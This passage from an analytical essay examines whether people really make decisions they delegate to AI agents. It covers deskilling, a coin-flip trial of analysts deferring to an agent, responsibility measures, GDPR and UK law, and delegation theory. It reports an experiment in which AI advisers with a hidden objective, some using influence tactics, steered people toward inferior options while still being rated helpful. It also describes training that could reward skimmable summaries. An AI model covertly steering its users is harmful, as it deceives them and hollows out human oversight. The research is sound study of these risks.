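Mitchell and colleagues also describe how careless approval could reinforce itself. Developers use signs of user satisfaction to evaluate and train agents. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may reward agents for producing more of them, making careful reading even rarer. They present this as a risk and do not report having observed the whole loop, but each step is plausible. Developers could cause it unintentionally by counting every approval as a success.

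### Losing the skill to supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over when they happen. But people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and skills fade without practice. The operator ends up with the hardest part of the job and little preparation for it, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on skills from running it manually, which later operators never had the chance to learn.

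In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the system, the doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after its introduction than before. The study was observational, so a change in workload or patients might account for some of the drop. If the AI system was the cause, the doctors lost some ability within months at a task they had done for years.

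Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence varies in quality. Some of it is developers' own accounts of feeling bored or distant from their code. Some comes from a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. One might expect this result when a tool does part of the work, and it does not show that people later write worse without the tool. Anthropic similarly summarises earlier research as finding that people who use AI become less engaged and put in less effort. People often use tools to save effort, and doing so becomes a loss only if they later need an ability they no longer have.

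Critics might also say that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising a series of actions as an agent works demands far more attention than assessing search results. That would make it harder to adapt, but it doesn't show that people will fail to, and the experienced Claude Code users may already be adapting.

Spotting growths is also a different skill from deciding what matters. A doctor who gets worse at spotting them could still be able to judge whether a biopsy is worth the risk. But the two skills are connected, because it takes some expertise to notice that there is a choice to make. Anthropic's study of coding sessions found that people who knew the subject matter recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, while coding proficiency did not give the same advantage. A farm economist who has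 never written the analysis code might still stop an agent from counting a smallholding as a tiny fraction of an estate, but someone who has long left the economics to agents might not. No study has yet followed people for long enough to see whether delegating trade-offs makes them worse at noticing or weighing them.

### Nominal control

The evidence most weakens the idea that a person's final approval ensures that human priorities determine the decision. The analysts were qualified, had time and could overrule the agent with one sentence. Yet in Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had all the formal authority while the agent had much of the real authority. The trial also casts doubt on figures that seem to show people in charge, such as the 70% of planning decisions that Anthropic's classifier attributed to users, because a transcript can show that a user stated a choice but not always where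 the preference behind it came from.

Someone who favours delegation could argue, with some justification, that openly handing over such decisions would at least be more honest. A cooperative that knew its agent was choosing the weights could ask what they were, whereas one that trusts an analyst's signature has no reason to ask. But being open about who decides is no evidence that the agent decides well. In the trial, a coin flip determined the agent's preference, and experts accepted it anyway. People's acceptance of an agent's view is therefore weak evidence that the view has merit.

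The trial's comparison of errors is better evidence for using agents, and other work supports it. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) found that security analysts who used a Microsoft agent to sort suspicious emails reached verdicts that were 77% more accurate than those of a control group. They also caught up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work. Microsoft was testing its own product, but accuracy is clearly defined for this task because an email either is an attempt at fraud or isn't.

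There is no correct answer to check against when deciding how much weight to give a small farm. If an agent writes better code than the analyst, the cooperative has a good reason to let it write the code, but that doesn't justify letting it decide whose harvest counts for more. The board could have settled that question in a sentence before any analyst or agent began work, if someone had told it the question existed.

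## Tests of who made a decision

Readers of the analysts' explanations could not have known that a coin flip had settled most of the analysis. An organization that wants its staff to keep making certain trade-offs themselves therefore needs another way to check that they do. Several tests exist, but they can give opposite results for the same decision. Some measure how much the agent influenced the decision, some measure how involved a person was, and others check whether anyone understood the decision well enough to answer for it.

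### Randomising the agent's view

An experimenter can randomly vary which option an agent favours and measure how much people's choices change. In the coin-flip trial, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that on the four analytical questions, analysts chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

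The effect also implies that the views analysts brought to the task settled at most about 28% of the decisions. Suppose that in 72 of every 100 decisions the analyst would have followed the agent whichever option it favoured, and in the other 28 would have chosen the same option regardless. The agent would have favoured that option by chance in about 14 of the 28, which gives the 86 matches. If some analysts deliberately went against the agent, even more of the others must have followed it, which leaves fewer than 28 decisions settled by the analysts' own views.

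Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could lead analysts to contradict their own estimates, for example whether analysts would recommend the advisory service even when their estimate fell short of the board's threshold. The difference was 23 points, but one at least that large would appear about 11% of the time if the agent's lean had no effect.

Researchers can use the same method when one option is clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. They rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral. The other two had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and one of these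 also used established influence tactics.

The hidden objective multiplied the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The resulting change in percentage points depends on how many people would have preferred it anyway. If 20% would have, the odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by five gives 5 to 4, or 56%, a rise of 36 points. If only 2% would have, the same multiplication gives about 9%. In the experiment, the shift reached 38 points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

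Asking the participants would not have revealed much of this. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% called one misaligned adviser helpful and 75.6% said the same of the other, compared with 87.2% for the neutral adviser. The gap was wider in the financial scenarios, but more than three quarters of participants still found each misaligned adviser helpful.

A large effect can't show whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they deferred to it. The trial of analysts also varied the agent's view but not the principal's priorities, which are what matter for telling whether the agent replaced or extended human judgment. Researchers could test this by varying the board's brief, telling half the analysts that the board cares about every farm equally and the other half that it cares about total output. If the weighting of farms followed the brief regardless of the agent's view, the board's judgment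 would have decided it.

The method can be adapted to a manager who has approved all two hundred of an agent's spending proposals. The firm could plant a few proposals that conflict with the manager's priorities, such as cutting staff training to pay for travel, and cancel any the manager approves. Airports test their screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. Five planted proposals would be enough for a rough test, because a manager who would reject half of such proposals has about a 3% chance of approving all five.

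Planting cases works only for trade-offs that somebody has thought of. It also can't show with certainty who made a particular past decision, since a manager who rejects planted cuts on Tuesday may have been too tired to notice a real one on Friday. People who expect planted cases may also read more carefully than usual, which helps the firm but makes the measurement less accurate.

### Measuring the uncertainty that remains

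A second approach needs no manipulation, only a record of what the machine recommended and what happened. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's output is known:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Z is the outcome, and Y is everything the automation produced, including the information it gathered, its analysis and the action it selected. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result known in advance has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. The score is 0 if the automation completely determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is unrelated to anything the automation did.

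The formula becomes simple for a reviewer who accepts or overrides yes-or-no recommendations. If recommendations and outcomes each split evenly between yes and no, and the reviewer agrees with a share *a* of the recommendations, the score is

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

| Share of recommendations the reviewer accepts | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 86% | 0.58 |
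| 50% | 1 |

The score can be much higher than the share of decisions that people settled. The 86% agreement seen in the trial of analysts gives a score of 0.58, but the randomised test shows that people's own views settled at most 28% of the questions. Entropy rises steeply as soon as an outcome stops being certain, so a few overrides add a lot to the score.

Random overrides raise the score as much as good ones. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and a skilled reviewer corrects every mistake and changes nothing else. The reviewer agrees with the agent in 95% of cases and scores 0.29, with 100% accuracy. A second reviewer reverses a random 5% of the recommendations without reading them. This reviewer also scores 0.29, but accuracy falls to 90.5%. A reviewer who ignored the agent and tossed a coin for each decision would get the maximum score of 1.

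Well-founded agreement lowers the score. If the agent improves until it is right 99% of the time, and the skilled reviewer checks just as carefully and still catches every mistake, the score drops from 0.29 to 0.08. Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that they are measuring the person's *unique* contribution, and that this reviewer now changes fewer outcomes. But if a firm set its staff a minimum score, it would reward them for disagreeing with the agent.

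Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had people in a laboratory classify items with help from automated systems of varying quality, then calculated each person's responsibility from their actions. A theoretical model's predictions correlated strongly with this measured responsibility and with how responsible people felt, except among people who were poor at the task but had a much better system. They relied on the system too little, which gave them more responsibility than was optimal under the model and made their results worse.

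The score also depends on how the evaluator describes the outcome. If the agent recommends every proposal to the manager who approves everything, and the only outcomes are yes and no, the outcome never varies, so H(Z) is 0 and the score is undefined. If the manager then rejects a single proposal, the score becomes 1, because the agent's constant "yes" gives no information about which one the manager will reject. If the evaluator instead describes the outcome as what the money buys, the agent's proposals determine it almost completely and the score stays close to 0.

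Douer and Meyer state most of the model's limits. The model assumes that the person and the system don't change over time, which is rarely true of agents whose developers release new models every few months. It attributes all remaining uncertainty to the person, so it counts a lapse of attention the same way as a considered objection. An evaluator who records only the agent's recommendation, and not the evidence and options the agent selected to show, will credit the person with some of the agent's influence.

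The model is more convincing as a warning about keeping a human in the loop. Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets and an operator who always makes the final decision. A sensible operator relies on the machine's classification more when it is more reliable, so a person working with a classifier much better than they are contributes little. In the model, it makes no difference whether the operator must authorise each strike or can only abort it, because the operator weighs the same information either way. Real operators might well behave differently, since aborting takes more effort than doing nothing. Douer and Meyer conclude that human responsibility is often low even when people perform major functions, and that policies which merely require a person in the loop are misleading.

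### Sorting conversations

Experiments and decision records cover only a small part of how people use agents. The Anthropic Economic Index covers far more by having a model classify samples of real conversations with Claude. Anthropic describes the two main categories, augmentation and automation, as showing whether people prefer to collaborate with Claude or delegate to it.

Anthropic's March 2026 report classified a million conversations into five types. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task with little further exchange. In a feedback loop, Claude does the task while the user passes back results, such as error messages. The report counts these two types as automation and the other three as augmentation. In task iteration, the user and Claude refine something together. In validation, Claude checks the user's work. In learning, the user wants an explanation.

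Companies use Anthropic's programming interface to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's September 2025 report found automation in 77% of business uses through this interface and in about half of conversations on the Claude.ai website. In November 2025, the website's conversations were 52% augmentation and 45% automation, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report. Three months later, augmentation on the website had increased slightly, and automation through the programming interface had decreased sharply.

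These figures describe how people interact with Claude, which is weak evidence of whose priorities decide the outcome. If a user asks Claude to rank a city's projects with a weight of 0.6 on safety and accepts the result without further discussion, the conversation is directive and counts as automation, although the user set the trade-off. If a user spends an hour asking what a city ought to care about and adopts Claude's answer, the conversation is learning and counts as augmentation. The analysts in the coin-flip trial worked back and forth with their agent for about an hour, so most of their sessions would probably count as augmentation too.

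Business use is particularly hard to interpret. A bank might send Claude a thousand payments a day through the programming interface, with instructions to refuse any that exceed the bank's chosen risk of fraud. Every call would look like pure automation, because the bank's staff settled the trade-off in a meeting that isn't in the transcript. Another bank might send the same payments without a threshold, and Claude would apply its default. A classifier could distinguish the two banks by their instructions, but the five types don't record the difference.

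A newer measure comes closer to showing who made a decision. Anthropic's June 2026 report rates how much room Claude has to decide on its own, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Calculations and translations score low because the request largely determines the answer, while games, websites and presentations score high. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of that gap came from people handing over more of the work on the same kinds of task. For example, a typical blog post took 13 exchanges in the chat and office products but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

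Part of this difference remained when the same class of model did the work, so how much people delegate seems to depend on the product they use as well as on which decisions they want to keep. But a task can leave a lot of room to decide without involving an important trade-off. A website offers hundreds of choices of colour and layout that its owner may not care about, whereas a translator of a medical leaflet has few choices but may have to trade precision against ease of reading, which could matter a great deal to patients.

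The same report finds that in work associated with higher-paid occupations, Claude produces more and users take more turns. Anthropic considers this pattern closer to augmenting labour than displacing it. That is a reasonable reading of who does the work, though the extra turns could come from users steering the agent, correcting its mistakes or answering its questions.

None of these categories shows whether people could go back to making a decision themselves. In a talk, *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, Alex Tamkin, who later worked on the coin-flip trial, suggested measuring when people hand over control and how easily they can recover it, including whether their skills decay and whether institutions become locked in to particular tools. A firm could run a simple test by having its staff make a week's decisions without the agent and checking whether they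 still know which trade-offs are involved.

### Tracking and tracing

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system under meaningful human control must meet a tracing condition as well as track human reasons. Its behaviour must be traceable to at least one of the people who designed or use it. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

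The council could also test tracking on the agent itself. In the city's choice, the bridge should overtake the bus depot when the weight on safety passes about 0.54, so the council could run the agent with weights from 0.4 to 0.7 and see where its choice changes. An agent that switches at 0.54 responds correctly to the weight, one that switches at 0.65 gives safety too little weight, and one that never switches ignores the council's weighting. The medical triage studies ran this kind of test by varying the stated harm of missing an emergency.

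To test tracing, a city could give the official in charge of its agent ten new cases, ask which option the agent will choose in each and why, and compare the answers with what the agent does. An official who does no better than chance doesn't understand the agent well enough to explain its trade-offs to a resident, even if that official signed for it. Getting all ten right would not prove that the official accepts responsibility, which depends partly on how the city assigns its duties.

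The tracking and tracing conditions catch failures that the other tests miss. A lift that has learned to keep executives waiting may fail tracking because it ignores a reason that matters, and tracing because nobody knows what it has learned. A person in a moral crumple zone has signed the decision but may lack the understanding that tracing requires. The conditions also allow for judgment exercised in advance. Douer and Meyer, who treat some causal contribution by the operator as necessary for meaningful control, would give a responsibility score of 0 to software that applies a legislature's rule for sharing out risk on the road. But the same software could satisfy both conditions, because its behaviour would depend on the legislature's reasons and legislators could explain them.

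Tests of who made a decision are harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, distinguish reasons close to an action, such as a driver's intention to overtake, from more distant ones, such as a society's concern for road safety. A car that refuses to speed when its driver is late responds to society's concern for safety and overrides the driver's intention. Whether that counts as meaningful human control depends on which reasons should take priority. That is itself a trade-off, so an engineer can't determine the answer from the car's behaviour alone.

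A principal can also be in a position to understand a trade-off without having thought about it. The cooperative's board could easily have understood the question of how to weight farms, but never considered it. To show that a principal judged a trade-off, an organization would need a record of what they compared and why they chose as they did, preferably made before they heard the agent's view.

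### What the law counts as a human decision

Legal tests were written to protect the people subject to a decision, so they work differently from tests designed to protect the decision-maker's judgment. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the grounds are a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

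Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators said in 2018 guidelines that a company can't avoid the article by adding a token human. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had taken part in the decisions, but the court found it had not shown that their part was much more than symbolic.

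The EU's Court of Justice went further later that year in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

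The ruling comes close to recognising real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because the court looked at the score's practical effect rather than the bank's right to ignore it. It also departs from the economists' division between prediction and judgment, under which SCHUFA predicted whether the applicant would repay and the bank judged how much risk was too much. The court had good reason to attribute the decision to SCHUFA, since otherwise the applicant might have had no way to find out how the score was produced. But we can't tell from the ruling who made the trade-off between risk and lending, and the court gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong.

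In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would widen the contract exception without changing what counts as human involvement.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead sets design requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, and Article 14 is unusual in naming such a psychological weakness. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products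 such as machinery and medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 establishes whether someone *could* exercise judgment. The analysts in the coin-flip trial had all these powers and seldom used them. To learn whether overseers use these powers, a regulator would need results from planted cases or records of how long the overseers spend and what they change.

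The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The old law generally prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with some exceptions. The new law mostly permits them if the organization provides safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

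In the UK, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), updated its draft guidance in March 2026, and its *What is ADM?* (2026) explains how organizations can tell whether the new rules apply to a decision. Chambers, a legal publisher, says in a summary for employers that the involvement must be active and genuine, which means a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

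That standard works better for shortlists than most of the other tests. The law firm Edwin Coe calls software that screens CVs or ranks candidates a textbook example of automated decision-making. Suppose an agent reduces 300 applicants to 10 and a manager interviews all 10. The manager is heavily involved in choosing whom to hire, but no person considered the other 290. Since the law protects each applicant separately, the manager's interviews don't make those 290 rejections human decisions.

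The standard for meaningful human involvement is still unsettled. In May, ICO (2026) reported evidence that organizations implement it inconsistently, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for further legislation that defines "meaningful". Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026 and a statutory code of practice after that.

The EU and UK rules also leave out many trade-offs. A city's choice between a bridge and a bus depot affects thousands of people, but it isn't a decision about an individual based on personal data. And because the rules depend on whether a person was involved in each decision, decisions made under a carefully considered policy can count as solely automated. This is often right for the person affected. A customer whose payment a bank refuses may need someone to look at their circumstances, however much thought the bank put into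 its rule.

### The approving manager and the bank's rule

The manager who approves all two hundred proposals and the bank that sets its fraud threshold once are useful test cases because in both, taking part in a decision and judging it can occur separately.

| Test | Manager who approves every proposal | Bank that writes its rule once |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised influence | Planted cuts to staff training separate a careful manager, who rejects them, from a careless one, who approves them | Varying the threshold changes which payments go through, so the bank's choice has an effect |
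| Remaining uncertainty | Undefined if the outcome is only yes or no, and 0 if it is what the money buys, for both kinds of manager | 0, because the software's output settles every payment |
| Usage classification | Probably automation, whether or not the manager reads the proposals | Automation, with no record of who chose the threshold |
| Tracking and tracing | A careful manager can satisfy both conditions, and a careless one fails tracing unless someone else understands and answers for the agent | Satisfied for the kinds of payment the bank considered, but doubtful for a stranded customer who needs to pay a hospital |
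| Legal tests | Do not apply to ordinary spending, and approval without reading would not count as meaningful involvement in a decision about a person | Solely automated, which matters legally if refusing the payment significantly affects the customer |

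## Rules for which decisions to hand over

An organization that can test who made a decision still has to choose which decisions its people should make. Decision theory can help by showing when a principal should expect a better result from an agent's choice than from her own. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that this depends on the agent's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), alignment (how closely its values match hers) and reach (the options and situations open to it).

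### When delegation pays

Their simplest example shows the effect of accuracy alone. The world is in state a or state b, and the principal thinks the two are equally likely. One option pays 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and the other does the reverse, so she expects 0 from either if she chooses alone. The agent knows more. In state a it considers a 80% likely, so it expects 0.6 from the option that pays in a. In state b it considers b 90% likely, so it expects 0.8 from the option that pays in b. The agent is never certain, but in both states it picks the option that pays, because it considers the true state more than 50% likely. The principal can therefore expect 1 from delegating.

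Differences in values can outweigh this advantage. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides alone, she opens it, and her expected payoff is 2. Bob learns one of the amounts that the box does not contain. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her expected payoff to about 2.33. But Bob overvalues opening the box by 4 points half the time and undervalues it by 3 points the other half. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, Alice would then get about 1.92 by letting him decide, so she should choose for herself even though Bob knows more.

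An agent's reach, meaning the range of options it has access to, can outweigh both its beliefs and its values. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice gets one of three boxes at random, while Bob gets one of five: the same three plus two that contain only gains. Alice's expected payoff is about 0.67 and Bob's is 1.9, so she should delegate to him even if he charges a fee of 1. An agent that can compare two hundred suppliers overnight has a similar advantage over a manager with time to phone three. But greater reach can also do harm, because it may include options the principal would never want anyone to take, such as manipulating the other side in a negotiation.

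Delegating every possible decision is much harder to justify than delegating one. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal who shares an agent's values should be willing to hand over every decision only if she totally trusts the agent's expectations. That is, whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she expects that too. Herrmann and colleagues extended the result to agents whose values may differ from hers. To hand over every decision to such an agent, she would have to adopt its preference between any two actions once she learned what it believes and wants. In practice, this requires near-perfect alignment.

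The proof starts with a single situation in which the council would know exactly what its agent thought and still prefer the bridge, while the agent preferred the bus depot. Someone could then construct a choice that matters only in that situation, and the council would lose by delegating it. An agreement to delegate everything would include that choice.

A principal can safely delegate a limited class of decisions even if she and her agent would disagree about some of them. Suppose she will be able to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. Her agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and she knows it is far too cautious, because it always rains after the first forecast and never after the second. Delegating the purchase can't hurt her. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent buys only when it is going to rain, and at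 other prices it does what she would have done alone. They would still disagree at a price of 0.9, where she would buy after hearing "60%" and the agent would refuse.

The same reasoning applies to values. If the council's weight on safety is 0.6 and the agent's is 0.5, they rank two projects differently only if the ranking flips somewhere between those weights. If this happens for hardly any pairs of the city's road repairs, the council can delegate road repairs without first matching the agent's priorities to its own.

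### Biased agents and biased advice

A principal who keeps a decision often has to rely on advice from the same agent she didn't trust to make it. The economist Wouter Dessein found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that she should often let the agent decide, accepting the agent's bias to avoid losing information.

Suppose a city needs to spend somewhere between nothing and $100 million on flood defences, and its council considers every amount in that range equally likely to be right. Its adviser knows the right amount but always wants to spend $10 million more. If the council delegates the decision, it overspends by $10 million. If it keeps the decision, the adviser has a reason to exaggerate and the council has a reason to discount the advice. The adviser can then credibly tell the council only whether the right amount is above or below $30 million. The council spends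 $65 million or $15 million accordingly, and typically misses by about $18 million. If the harm from a miss grows with its square, delegating is better until the adviser's bias reaches about $29 million. Beyond that, the council should ignore the adviser and spend $50 million.

This argument is weaker for an AI agent that developers have trained to report honestly, since the council could ask for the figure and then apply its own priorities. It is also weaker if the council doesn't know about the bias, because Dessein's principal knows how biased the agent is and discounts its advice accordingly. In the experiment Nonalgorithmic describes, people didn't know their adviser had a hidden objective, and the adviser shifted their preferences even though they still made the decision themselves.

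Herrmann and colleagues make the principal uncertain about the agent's values, which is more realistic for AI. But they assume, as Dessein does, that both sides can rank every pair of options and act to get the best expected result. A council that finds neither the bridge nor the depot better has no such ranking, so the theory doesn't define near-perfect alignment with its values. Herrmann and colleagues reply that if broad delegation is hard to justify even for ideally rational agents, it will be harder for opaque ones. That supports their warning about delegating everything, but not their more encouraging result about limited delegation. The models also include only outcomes, so they leave out people's reasons for making decisions themselves regardless of who would decide better.

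### Asking or acting

An agent in the middle of a task only has to decide whether to ask about a particular choice. It should ask when the expected loss from weighing the priorities wrongly is greater than the loss from interrupting the user.

Suppose the city's agent thinks the council's weight on safety is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6. The bridge would then score 60 or 64, an average of 62, and the depot 62.5 or 60, an average of 61.25. Without asking, the agent should choose the bridge. If it asked, it could choose the depot at 0.5 and the bridge at 0.6, for an average of 63.25. Choosing the bridge unasked therefore loses 1.25 points on average, and the agent should ask only if asking costs less than that. In general, if V(x, w) is the value of option x at weight w, the question is worth

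E[max V(x, w)] − max E[V(x, w)],

where each maximum is over the options and each average (E) is over the weights the principal might have.

To compare this with the cost of asking, someone has to put both in the same units. If the council would pay $20,000 for one more point, the answer is worth $25,000, which easily justifies ten minutes of a meeting. The answer to a similar question about where to put a bench might be worth $5. If forty similar choices are coming up and the council's answer would apply to all of them, it is worth up to forty times as much.

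A question is worth less when the answer is unreliable. If the council's reply has only an 80% chance of matching the weight it would settle on after careful thought, the question is worth 0.6 points instead of 1.25. So a tired councillor who taps the first button lowers the value of asking as well as the quality of the decision. Asking also causes delay and takes attention from other work. Wilmers and colleagues found that attention was the bottleneck at Anthropic. Frequent questions also make people read each one less carefully.

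A more serious weakness is that the agent estimates its own uncertainty. If it is wrongly sure that the weight is 0.6, it will calculate that asking is worth nothing. A principal can partly guard against this by listing choices the agent must always ask about.

Current agents ask more when tasks are harder. The software company Cosmic reports Anthropic figures showing that, on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. The gu-log blog post *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) notes that when Claude stopped, it was most often to offer the user a choice. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and the figures don't show whether the benefits of its questions outweighed the drawbacks.

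Agents that asked a person before every irreversible action would rarely need to ask. According to the personal wiki jc-aiwiki, only 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's public programming interface were irreversible. However, this rule would miss important choices that are easy to reverse, such as which options to shortlist.

### Escalating when the ranking flips

The ask-or-act calculation needs a probability for each weight. That makes sense if the council has a settled weight that the agent doesn't know. But if the council considers every weight from 0.45 to 0.65 permissible, there may be no true weight. The agent can still check whether the ranking changes within that range, as an ensemble of scorers would, and if it does, pass the decision to a person. It would escalate the choice between the bridge and the depot, because their order changes at a weight of about 0.54, and reject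 the car park without asking.

This rule reserves people's attention for cases in which their priorities could change the answer. Its main drawback is that it also escalates many trivial choices. Two depot sites a street apart might swap ranks within the range of permissible weights without ever differing by more than half a point. An agent can filter these out by escalating only when every option would be noticeably worse than another at some permissible weight. The bridge falls 5.75 points behind the depot at a weight of 0.45, and the depot falls 7.25 points behind the bridge at 0.65, so the agent would still escalate this choice under any sensible threshold.

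Flips also become more common as the number of objectives grows. An agent that weighs safety, service, cost, noise and carbon emissions, with a wide permissible range for each, could escalate nearly everything. The council would then need to narrow some of the ranges, which means making part of the trade-off in advance.

Nobody has tested the rule on open-ended work. The nearest evidence comes from Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, who trained small language models to decline to decide when a cost was missing, but they used much simpler problems.

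### Committing first and hearing both sides

When an agent passes a decision to a person, how it presents the decision affects whether the person really makes it. As a precaution, people can write down which way they lean, and why, before they see the agent's view. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree more often with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. KIberblick recommends writing a short note before the first prompt, so that the person's own view becomes the starting point.

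Committing to a position first won't fully protect people from an agent's influence. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, analysts who had already taken a position still often adopted the agent's when it differed from theirs. The trial did not test the rule, because the researchers didn't ask a random half of the analysts to commit first. A written note would at least have made the influence visible, because a reviewer who sees that an analyst began with one measure of productivity and ended with another can ask what changed their mind.

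Writing down a view before consulting the agent takes time, and people may defend a poor first view because they have written it down. In earlier experiments, people who had made up their minds similarly resisted correct AI advice. The rule therefore works better for deciding how much each priority matters than for making forecasts. A councillor can decide how much safety matters before consulting the agent, but should wait for the engineers' survey before judging how safe the bridge is.

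Another precaution is to have the agent make the best case for each option. KIberblick lists this among the researchers' own proposals. Hearing each case would give people arguments to weigh, even if they wouldn't think to ask about the alternatives.

Presenting both cases gives people more to read. It can also create false balance, since an agent told to defend every option will argue even for weak ones such as the car park. The agent should therefore make both cases only after ruling out the options that lose at every permissible weight. It might also unintentionally argue better for the option it favours. A firm could check for this by having separate agents write the two cases and varying which one people read first. The trial had no group that heard both sides, so whether hearing both would reduce deference is unknown. Even if it did, people might only become less predictable, because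 they would pick whichever case was better written.

Both precautions would be wasted on hundreds of small approvals. According to KIberblick, the researchers recommend that teams settle which decisions need a person's own judgment and set aside time for them. Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate friction at strategic points and rotating the people who oversee agents so that they stay alert.

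### Setting goals and leaving the means

Central banks have a long-established way to divide decisions. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished goal independence, the freedom to choose goals, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to pursue them. They argued that a central bank should have instrument independence but not goal independence. The Bank of England works roughly this way. The government sets an inflation target, now 2%, and the Bank sets the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter.

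A principal can set an agent's objectives, their weights and the limits, and leave the agent to choose the steps. This lets people concentrate on what they want and leaves technical choices to whoever is better at them. Anthropic's study of coding sessions found that many people already divide coding work with agents in roughly this way. *An Introduction to Agent Engineering* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the study and reports that people with deeper expertise got five times as much output per session. The study didn't randomise how people divided the work, so it can't show that this division caused better results.

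The evidence from central banks is older and also observational. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no clear loss of growth. Inflation is unusually easy to check because statistical agencies publish it every month. A council has no comparable figure to show how well its agent balanced safety and service.

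A target also leaves some trade-offs to whoever chooses the means. After a jump in energy prices, the Bank of England can bring inflation down quickly or accept a slower fall to protect jobs. The 2% target doesn't determine how much weight to give those jobs. An agent with a clear goal has similar room to decide how much risk or delay to accept, and the principal may need to set limits on that too.

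People may also fail to notice when an agent uses poor means. In an Anthropic experiment where AI agents made deals for people, those represented by a weaker model got clearly worse prices. They still rated their deals about as fair as people with a stronger model did (4.06 on average, compared with 4.05), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Of the 28 people who had used both models in different rounds, 11 preferred the round with the weaker one. People who let an agent choose the means should therefore compare the results with a benchmark, such as recent prices for the same item, rather than rely on their own satisfaction.

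### Reviewing standing weights

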